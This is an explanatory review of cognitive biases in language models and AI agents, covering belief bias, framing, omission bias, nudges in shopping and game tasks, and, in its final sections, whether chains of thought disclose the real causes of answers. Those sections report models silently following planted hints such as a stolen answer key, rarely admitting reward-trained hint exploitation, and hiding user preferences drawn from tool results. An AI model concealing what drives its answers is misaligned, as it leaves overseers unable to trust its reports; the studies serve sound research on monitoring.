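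| Model | Logic and intuition agree | They conflict | Belief bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 1.4 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 points |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | 28.0 points |

The bias averaged 10.8 points across all 14 models. The reasoning model Qwen3-Next Thinking had nearly as large a bias as Llama 3.3 70B (about 32 points), which answers without a long chain of thought, so training a model to reason does not by itself remove the bias. Models that answer nearly every question correctly have almost no room to show a bias. According to Lampinen and colleagues, content effects are usually stronger in harder tasks, so harder syllogisms might bring the bias back in the best models.

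Some evidence about the cause of belief bias in models comes from Kim and colleagues, who in 2025 traced which parts of a model's network it uses to solve syllogisms. According to the summary of their findings in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), models learn a way of reasoning that is independent of content, but it is entangled with their knowledge of the world. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) adds that the interference comes from additional attention heads, components that pass information between tokens. If this is right, belief bias in models is not simply a failure to learn logic. Some psychologists also describe human belief bias as a conflict between logic and belief, but many different mechanisms would fit that description.

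Both papers describe entries to a competition for systems that judge arguments by form alone. The UFAL-CUNI system uses a language model to translate each sentence into formal logic, then passes the result to a theorem prover, a program that checks validity mechanically. Beliefs about students or professors cannot affect this check. The translation can still go wrong, and an agent would have to recognise that a problem calls for such a tool.

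### Errors that people seldom make

Other experiments found that models' mistakes mostly don't resemble people's. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve problems, including the Linda problem, the selection task and the Monty Hall problem. Each model answered each problem ten times. The researchers read the reasoning as well as the answer, and counted an error as human-like only if it matched a known human bias. The table converts their percentages into numbers of answers out of 120.

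| Model | Correct | Human-like error | Other error | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 78 | 15 | 26 | 1 |
| Bard | 71 | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 26 | 53 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26 | 20 | 73 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29 | 4 | 84 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 0 | 46 | 50 |

Only 80 of the 419 errors, or 19%, were human-like. The others included faulty logic and cases where a model reasoned correctly but then gave a different answer. Some right answers also rested on faulty reasoning, including 28 of Bard's 71. Models often gave different answers when asked the same question again, so part of the error was random rather than a bias.

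Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi disagree with Bini and colleagues largely because the two groups counted errors differently. Bini and colleagues used a version of the Linda problem in which the only wrong answer is the one people tend to give, so every error counted as human-like. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi could find other kinds of error because they examined the models' reasoning. In one case, Llama 2 7B wrote that the Monty Hall contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, then concluded that switching made no difference. Many people give the same answer, but they do so because they think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car. A person would be unlikely to reason as the model did, even though its answer alone would count as a human-like error.

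The models also differed. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested several weak ones that got most of the problems wrong. They cite earlier work by Hagendorff and colleagues on OpenAI's models, which found that wrong answers were mostly odd in small models, mostly the intuitive human ones in larger models, and largely absent in GPT-4. Human-like errors may therefore appear only in models that are capable enough to produce the intuitive answer but not capable enough to find the correct one.

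Lampinen and colleagues' results don't conflict with this. A syllogism also allows only one wrong answer, but their conclusion comes from comparing answers on believable and unbelievable content. Random or careless errors would have been about equally common with both.

### Where the biases come from

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. Biases from human writing would enter at this stage. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of instructions with good answers, and often also on people's ratings of its answers. Biases from human examples or ratings would enter during fine-tuning.

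Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the pretrained versions of OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and separately on the other's. They repeated each combination three times with different random starting points, which gave twelve models. They then scored every model on 32 biases by comparing its answers to prompts with and without a biasing element.

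If fine-tuning data caused the biases, models with the same data should have had similar scores. The pretrained model turned out to matter more. Treating each model's 32 scores as a point in space, the researchers measured the average distance between models:

| Models grouped by | Distance within a group | Distance between groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |

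The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. But even for the pretrained model, the two distances differed by only about 12%, so much of the variation had other causes, including randomness in training.

Fine-tuning still seems necessary for some biases to appear. On valid syllogisms, OLMo and T5 had belief-bias scores near zero before fine-tuning (0.04 and −0.03). After each was fine-tuned on its own data, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50, where a negative score means the reverse of the human bias. When each was fine-tuned on the other's data instead, most versions of OLMo still scored below zero and most versions of T5 above it, so the pretrained model apparently influenced the direction of the bias.

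The experiment supports pretraining as the main source, but it doesn't show that human bias in the text was responsible. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and network design, and either could affect the scores. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike in these respects, so the replication is more informative than the original experiment on this point.

The experiment also provides little evidence about training on human ratings, because Itzhak and colleagues swapped only instructions and example answers. Bini and colleagues suspect that such ratings make advanced models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate, but they tested neither idea. Their older models were also trained on human ratings, so the ratings could explain the difference in preferences only if the newer models' training was more extensive or more effective. Itzhak and other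 co-authors had found in 2024 that fine-tuning, including on human ratings, could strengthen belief bias and two other biases.

The wording of a prompt can also create or remove a bias. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues studied the tendency to describe an option more favourably after choosing it. Changes as small as adding "to you" to the prompt could greatly alter the result, and the bias grew when the prompt implied that the model controlled the choice.

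Bini and colleagues tried to reduce models' biases with prompts. Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by only 3 to 4 percentage points. They also gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on how people misjudge gambles and told them to avoid those mistakes. On three questions about gambles, this lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points compared with the simple instruction. The researchers attribute this to information overload. Alternatively, the summary may have made typical human choices more prominent in the context, leading the models to follow them.

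## Framing, defaults and suggestions in the choices agents make

Unlike logic puzzles, many of the choices people hand over to agents have no right answer. If an office manager doesn't mind which of two brands of paper an agent buys, neither purchase is a mistake. Researchers can still test whether the choice depends on something that should make no difference, such as the wording of a question or which option a web page has ticked by default.

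### The same outcome in different words

Tversky and Kahneman introduced the best-known test of this kind, the disease problem, in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

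| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | 200 people saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so the two sure options are the same, and so are the two gambles. It is reasonable to prefer either the sure option or the gamble, but the framing effect is a change in preference when only the wording changes. Some later studies found a smaller effect. In the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which covers 42 countries, 66.2% of respondents chose the sure option when the question was about lives saved and 36.5% when it was about deaths. The gap was 30 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original study.

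The psychologist David Mandel has objected that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two sure options differ. As with the Linda problem, a fair test has to rule out such readings. A test of a model also needs new numbers and a new story to avoid contamination. More capable models are not necessarily immune, since Bini and colleagues found that their preferences were often more human-like than those of less capable models.

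### Acting and failing to act

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. In experiments that Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published in 1990, people were reluctant to vaccinate a child when the vaccine could kill the child, even if the disease was much more likely to do so.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. When breaking a moral rule would have led to a better outcome, the models usually favoured doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people.

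A second study, with 490 people, found the same omission bias, along with a tendency to answer "no" that people did not share. All the models except GPT-4o showed this tendency, whichever action "no" stood for. It can look like omission bias if "yes" always means acting, so researchers have to ask the question both ways. For example, if a model favours acting 20% of the time when "yes" means acting and 60% of the time when "no" does, the wording alone accounts for the 40-point gap, and the average of 40% better reflects the model's willingness to act.

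Both biases persisted in more natural dilemmas where people showed neither, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The preference for inaction is less clearly a mistake, since many moral theories hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. It is harder to defend changing a moral decision because the question was reworded so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings.

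Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers also changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. Results from one set of dilemmas in one format are therefore weak evidence of what a model prefers.

### A game with hidden prizes

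While the experiments above asked models for an opinion, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, had fourteen models play a game that other researchers had designed to study nudges in people. The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row is a type of prize. The value of each prize is visible, but the number of prizes in each basket is hidden. The player can pay to reveal cells one at a time, and then chooses a basket. The models played in text, calling one tool to reveal a cell and another to choose a basket.

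The prize values always add up to 30 points, and a basket holds five prizes of each type on average, so choosing blindly earns about 150 points. The best balance between searching and saving earns about 184.

An earlier version of the study, by Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, covered only eight models but includes the full instructions. They contain this example, in which prize A is worth 23 points, prize B is worth 7, and each reveal costs 2:

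1. The player reveals three cells. Basket 2 has four A prizes, basket 4 has five A prizes, and basket 3 has three B prizes.
2. The player chooses basket 4, which turns out to have four B prizes as well.
3. The basket is worth 5 × 23 + 4 × 7 = 143 points. The reveals cost 6, which leaves 137.

Revealing the B cell was a poor use of 2 points. The counts usually lie between 3 and 7, so an A cell can raise or lower the expected value of a basket by up to 46 points, while a B cell can change it by only 14. A good player would have revealed another A cell instead.

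Cherep and colleagues added four kinds of nudge:

- **Default.** Before revealing anything, the player could accept the basket with the most prizes in total, which is the best one if all prizes are worth the same.
- **Suggestion.** A message recommended a random basket and showed its highest count for free. It came either at the start or after the player had picked a basket.
- **Highlight.** Cells in one random row cost 1 point to reveal instead of 3.
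- **Optimal nudge.** Six cells were visible from the start. A resource-rational model of human search had picked three of them to help players as much as possible.

### How strongly models followed the nudges

The table compares people with the models that differed most from them. For the highlight, it shows how often the first reveal came from the cheap row. A highlight is "good" if the cheap row has the most valuable prize and "poor" otherwise.

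| Nudge | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 88% | 99–100% in six models |
| Early suggestion | 35% | Higher in at least eight models |
| Late suggestion | 25% | 42–77% in many models, 7% in o3 Mini, 13% in Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Good highlight | 94% | 24% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1% in Claude 3 Haiku |
| Poor highlight | 57% | 83–100% in eight models |

The strongest reasoning models, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people on any of these nudges. Defaults also influence people, who chose the default basket 37 percentage points more often than when it was offered without a nudge (51%).

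Following a nudge more often than people do isn't necessarily a mistake. The scores help to show when it is, and the 2025 version reports them in detail for the default:

| Player | Average points without a default | With a default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| o3 Mini | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |

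These four models always took the default, so they ended up with the same baskets and exactly the same score. They did slightly better than people, though the difference could be due to chance. Accepting every default was a good policy in this game. People accepted defaults less often, but they accepted good and bad ones at about the same rate, so they were no better than the models at telling them apart.

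The suggestions lowered the models' scores more. GPT-4o earned 171.4 points without a suggestion, but none of the eight models averaged more than 158.9 with an early one. GPT-4o therefore lost at least 12 points, although it could have ignored the suggestion and searched as before. People's scores barely changed when they received a suggestion.

The poor highlight is harder to judge. Suppose the cheap row has a prize worth 13 points and another row has one worth 16. Revealing a cell in the cheap row gives the player almost as much information for a third of the price, so starting there is sensible. If the cheap row's prize were worth 1 point, starting there would be a mistake. An average over both kinds of case can't show how many of the models' first reveals were mistakes.

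### Similar scores from different strategies

Without a default, GPT-3.5 Turbo earned 146 points and GPT-4o Mini 143, but they played differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose a basket without revealing anything, while GPT-4o Mini often spent points to uncover whole rows or columns. Revealing all 25 cells of the largest table takes 50 points, which can easily cancel the benefit of finding a better basket.

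Other models revealed cells in patterns with no obvious connection to the prizes. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the columns on the left, and Claude 3 Haiku also tended to reveal cells along the diagonal. People spread their reveals evenly over the table.

The optimal nudge experiment distinguishes following a cue from using information well. Players always started with six visible cells, but the researchers varied how useful those cells were. People earned 163 points when all six were random, 170 when three showed extreme values, and 175 when the resource-rational model had picked three. GPT-5's scores rose in the same order, from 172 to 177 to 180. GPT-4o Mini accepted every default, but more useful cells didn't improve its choices. Its scores stayed between about 130 and 138, below the score for choosing blindly.

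### What reasoning gains and costs

Cherep and colleagues also ran three of the strongest models with different amounts of reasoning. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time. With a medium amount, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all took it less often than people did. The fall in GPT-5's rate is good evidence that reasoning matters, because it compares a single model with different amounts of reasoning. Asking models to think step by step, or showing them games that people had played, did little to reduce their sensitivity to nudges.

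The benefit of more reasoning was uneven. GPT-5 accepted early suggestions 64% of the time with minimal reasoning and still did so 60% of the time with low reasoning. More reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to follow a poor highlight but made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to follow one.

In the default game, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run with low reasoning as with minimal reasoning, and more than 100 times as much with medium reasoning. Paying that much to resist the default was poor value, because always accepting it earned about as much as the best model did. Resisting a bad suggestion is worth more, but an agent can't know in advance which kind of nudge it will face. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when a default was present, perhaps because it used the extra reasoning to evaluate the offer.

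### Agents that operate a shop's web page

In the basket game, every cue was a line of text. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a web browser. Each agent bought six groceries for a meal with friends, choosing between two products for each. In one condition, one of the two products was already selected on the page. In another, one product was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers switched the favoured product for half of the agents, so if the cue had no effect, agents should have chosen the favoured product 50% of the time.

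They ran 3,600 agents built on six models, half with reasoning switched off and half with it set to high:

| Condition | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No nudge | About 50% | About 50% |
| Default | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

High reasoning weakened the effect of the default and strengthened the effect of the satisfaction label. Halimeh and colleagues relate this to dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking in people. On this view, a default works because nobody stops to think about it, while information about other customers only has an effect if it is considered.

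The averages don't show how much the models differed. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning cut acceptance of the default from 84% to 48%, about the rate expected by chance. In GPT-5.4-mini, it raised the share following the satisfaction label from 91% to 99%. The first effect appeared mainly in the larger models and the second mainly in the smaller ones, so not every model showed both. Some models also had no room to change, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed the satisfaction label every time with or without reasoning.

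These choices were also not clearly errors. The agents had to select their "preferred" product, but nobody had told them what to prefer. If two cartons of milk are otherwise similar, customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose one, and a model that reasons more should perhaps give it more weight. Keeping the preselected carton does no harm if the agent has no reason to prefer the other. The agents were also prompted to follow the website's instructions carefully, which may have made them more compliant. A stricter test would give the agent a clear preference, such as for the cheapest milk, and preselect something else, as in the cartridge example.

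Both nudges also worked in the original human experiment, though less strongly. People who enjoy thinking hard were only slightly less affected by the default, and not consistently. But comparing people with different habits of thought is not the same as changing how much a single model reasons.

If a lack of deliberation makes defaults powerful, models that don't deliberate should be especially prone to them. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted version of the shopping test on three fast models that choose an option without generating text. Consistent with this prediction, the models kept the default in 97.5 to 99.9% of choices. They followed social information in 75 to 96%. However, the browser agents with reasoning switched off responded more strongly to social information than to defaults, so the amount of reasoning can't be the only difference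 between the two kinds of model.

### Position, order and first offers

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, varied prices, ratings and short persuasive messages in a realistic online shop and found that all three substantially changed what agents bought. The same group reports that subtle edits to images can shift the choices of both vision-language models and people.

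A product's position on the page can also affect whether an agent chooses it. Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, randomised product positions in a mock online shop so that differences in the products could not explain an advantage for one position. All the models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. People also tend to favour options near the top of a page, and sellers design their listings accordingly. If each model prefers a different column, sellers have no single best position to compete for, and a product's sales could change when customers switch to an agent built on another model.

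The order in which proposals arrive can also affect an agent's choice. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which agents acting for customers deal with agents acting for businesses. The customers' agents strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received. Microsoft's researchers estimate that this made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality.

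Someone who hires the first plumber to reply may be saving time and trouble. An agent can compare ten offers in seconds, so it has much less reason to stop at the first, though each additional offer still uses computation and context space. Researchers could test whether the agent is saving resources or favours whatever comes first by giving it all the offers at once and varying only their order.

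Developers can try to detect and remove attacks such as hidden instructions on a web page, but they cannot remove every cue of this kind, because every page has to put something at the top. Cherep told Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, that nudges will always exist and that agents therefore need training to make good decisions despite them.

### A business decision repeated many times

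Some choices do have a calculable best answer. In the newsvendor problem, a seller has to order stock before knowing how much customers will want. Suppose each item costs c, sells for p, and is worthless if unsold. Ordering one more item pays as long as p times the chance of selling it is greater than c. The best order q* therefore satisfies

P(demand ≤ q*) = (p − c) / p

If an item sells for 12 and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300, the best order is 225 when the item costs 3 and 75 when it costs 9. People tend to order too little in the first case and too much in the second, which looks like anchoring on the average demand of 150. They also chase demand, ordering more after a busy day even when one day's demand doesn't help predict the next day's.

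Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, had GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model decide how much stock to order over many rounds, with feedback after each. All three made the error typical of people in this task. GPT-4 deviated from the best order by up to 70% more than people did, while GPT-4o ordered close to the best amount. The models also chased recent demand significantly more than people did.

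Expected loss grows faster than the deviation from the optimal order. With the numbers above and an item cost of 3, the optimal order is 225, and the expected loss from ordering q is (q − 225)²/50. A person who orders 185, which is 40 too few, loses 32 of a possible 1,012.5 in expected profit. A deviation 70% larger means ordering 157, which loses about 92, nearly three times as much.

Liu and colleagues describe a "paradox of intelligence", in which the more sophisticated GPT-4 overthinks the problem and does worse than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is the later model, and two models are too few to establish a link between sophistication and bias. All three models tested are also old. Liu and colleagues conclude that the biases come from the models' architecture rather than a lack of knowledge, because they persisted when the models received the formula for the best order. That result shows that having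 the formula wasn't enough, but the models might have applied it badly or given too much weight to the recent demand figures in their context. An agent that passed the formula to a calculator would avoid some of these errors.

### Effort and doubt

These differences may exist because people have two protections against nudges. They may ignore a message because considering it takes effort, and they may doubt the motives of whoever wrote it. A model receives every word in its context and may have neither protection.

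A wish to save effort explains little of the pattern. Accepting a default is the easiest option, so this wish should make people accept defaults more often than models do, but they accepted them less often. Effort fits the responses to late suggestions better, because someone who has already picked a basket may not bother to consider another. However, o3 Mini accepted even fewer late suggestions than people did, presumably for a different reason. In GPT-5, more reasoning led to fewer accepted defaults, so it seems to help an agent resist a default, which is the reverse of what the effort explanation would suggest.

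Doubt can't explain the results for the poor highlight, because eight models were much more likely than people to start with the cheap row even though nobody recommended it. Models also don't trust every source equally. In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, agents were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose those with an endorsement.

However, models' trust ratings may not predict whose advice they follow. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models to rate the trustworthiness of human experts and algorithms, and the models rated the human experts higher. But when shown how one expert and one algorithm had performed and asked to bet on one of them, the models chose the algorithm disproportionately often, even when it had done worse.

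Cherep and colleagues raise another possibility, that models are too ready to treat anything in their context as an instruction. In a chat, someone who writes "consider basket 6" usually wants the model to consider it. This could explain why models accept random suggestions, but not why two of them nearly always rejected late ones.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people and models the same suggestion from a friend, a seller who earns a commission, or a random draw. If doubt protects people, they should discount the seller's advice more than models do. The experiment could also test the role of effort by requiring more clicks to decline a default than to accept it.

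## Whether a model's stated reasoning reveals the cause of its answer

The reason an agent gives for following a suggestion, either when asked or in the chain of thought it wrote before acting, may not be the actual cause. An experimenter can learn the cause by changing who makes the suggestion, but that takes more work. In the cartridge example, the agent might tell the manager that it signed up for monthly deliveries because a subscription saves reordering. That is a sensible reason, but the agent may have clicked only because "Yes" was already selected. People also give sensible reasons that had little to do with what they did.

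### Reasons people give for their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

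In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Some of these reasons may have been true, because about half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway. The experiment can't show which students the word pairs influenced.

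Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people infer the causes of their judgements from what seems plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than observing them directly. In one test of this idea, some students read an extract from a novel that included a description of a baby's messy crib, and others read it without the description. The description had no measurable effect on the extract's emotional impact. Yet 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect.

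On this account, people report a cause correctly when it is both noticeable and plausible, though they can also be right by luck. In an older experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Most were stuck until he casually set one cord swinging, and just under a third later said that this had helped. When he first showed some of them a different hint, known to be useless, they all credited that one.

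Other psychologists soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also reanalysed one of the supporting studies and found clear evidence that its participants had some access to the causes of their judgements. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics have misunderstood what introspection is about. For example, a shopper might truthfully report that the pair on the right felt smoothest without knowing that it felt that way because she handled it last.

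### Defending a choice one did not make

A later experiment made it possible to tell when an individual person gave a false reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of face photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

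Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including everyone who later said they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to detect. The researchers call this effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a follow-up with jam and tea in which people detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

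Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the substituted face had, which is confabulation about reasons rather than about sight. Independent raters found the explanations for substituted faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. However, some participants still gave their original reasons and described the face they had first chosen, for example by praising the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling in the photograph they now held.

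The model in Serval's bookkeeping experiment similarly continued from an altered count, but it had only its context to rely on, whereas a person who has just chosen a face has at least some memory of it.

### Omitted causes, false causes and late reasoning

Suppose the agent in the cartridge example clicked "Continue" because "Yes" was preselected. Its chain of thought might discuss prices and delivery dates but not mention the preselection. It might instead give a false cause, such as that the manager had asked for regular deliveries. Or the choice might already have been fixed when the model began to write its reasoning, so the reasoning had no effect on it.

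These faults need different tests. Researchers test for an omitted cause by changing the suspected cause and checking whether it appears in the chain of thought. They test for a false cause by comparing the chain with a record of events or with the model's internal workings. They test whether the reasoning came too late to matter by cutting or altering the chain and seeing whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues ran this last test on Claude models and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

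A model's stated reasoning can correctly name the cause of its answer even when it was written too late to affect that answer. For example, a model might decide to copy a hint and only then write "the hint says C, so I choose C".

### Inserting a hint that changes the answer

Most research has tested whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test in 2023 by adding a biasing feature to prompts, such as a suggested answer or example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models' answers shifted towards the one the feature favoured, but their chains of thought gave other reasons.

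Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025. They asked a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, selected the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and calculated

disclosure rate = chains that acknowledge using the hint / answers that the hint changed

According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used from the prompt 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

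Young ran a larger version on 12 open reasoning models. He gave each model 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows five of the hints and omits the sixth, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought depended on the hint, while a second method mainly searched for keywords such as "professor".

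| Hint | Answers changed | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, mainly by keywords |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects the answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

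The large gap for the professor hint shows how much the results depend on what counts as disclosure. A model might mention the professor's opinion in its chain of thought, then reach the same answer by a separate argument. The keyword method would count this as disclosure, but a judge might not.

The lowest disclosure rate in the table, 35.5%, is probably too low, because a model may switch answers for reasons unrelated to a hint and then have no influence to disclose. Moving the wrong answer to the top of the list was followed by 186 switches to that answer. If the same number of switches after "You chose this answer before" had nothing to do with the hint, the disclosure rate among the remaining 464 would be about 50%. This correction is rough because the reordering may itself have influenced some answers.

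### Whether newer models disclose more

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate in Young's test was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, so the higher rate doesn't show that the model had improved, though the hosted model may also have changed.

Comparing older and newer models within Young's test is fairer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, disclosed 89.9% of the hints that changed its answers, 15 percentage points more than R1. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed 68.3%, compared with 56.3% for the older QwQ-32B. Disclosure seems to have improved in these two families, though not for every hint. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed the professor's influence only 24.2% of the time. Across all 12 models, the disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with model size.

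Users who read only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this gap as a sign that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one answer to a multiple-choice question, so the models had little reason to discuss the hint.

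### Preferences that an agent finds for itself

In these tests, the hint is in the prompt, but an agent often picks up information elsewhere, for example by opening an email. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether where a hint appears affects whether models disclose it. The tests covered 15 open models, including the very large DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

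One question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also received evidence that the user was liberal or conservative. This was either a plain summary or raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model had to infer the user's politics. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. Other questions tested other preferences, such as for expert or beginner-level answers. A judge then checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

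The researchers combined two rates:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × share of those whose chains don't state the decision

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those answers have reasoning chains that omit the decision, the model silently adopts the preference in 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4).

All 15 models disclosed the decision less often when the preference came from a tool result than from a user message, and less often when they had to infer it from raw material than when they read a summary. They adopted the preference without disclosing it 3 to 21 percentage points more often when it came from a tool result. The difficulty of reading raw material doesn't fully explain the lower disclosure. Among the 11 models whose clarity ratings the researchers collected, disclosure was still an estimated 13 to 14 percentage points lower for raw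 material that was as clear as the summary.

Some answers probably matched the preference by chance, since each question had only two sides. The researchers reduced such matches by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence. But answers followed the preference only 43 to 58% of the time, and least often when the model had to infer the preference from a tool result. Chance matches may therefore make up a larger share of the matching answers in that condition, which would exaggerate the difference in disclosure.

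Instructing the models to say how each source shaped their answer narrowed the gap in silent adoption between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, the main reason was that silent adoption rose for user messages. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. More reasoning reduced silent adoption in the GPT-OSS models but did not clearly reduce it in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

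A chain of thought can also disclose a model's reasons and still mislead the reader about the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that depart from a source document they are supposed to follow. In its chains, GPT-4o mostly discussed the document's structure without mentioning the departure, while Claude Sonnet replaced the task with a safety assessment. Such a chain may accurately describe how the model reached its answer, but a reader would need the original instruction to notice that the model had done something else.

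### How a model adds and how it says it adds

Looking inside a model can reveal that its explanation is false. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke the model's internal activity into interpretable components and followed how these affected one another. One path estimated the sum at about 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5, and together the two paths gave 95.

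When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The explanation is partly right, because the model did combine the last digits, but the researchers found no sign of carrying.

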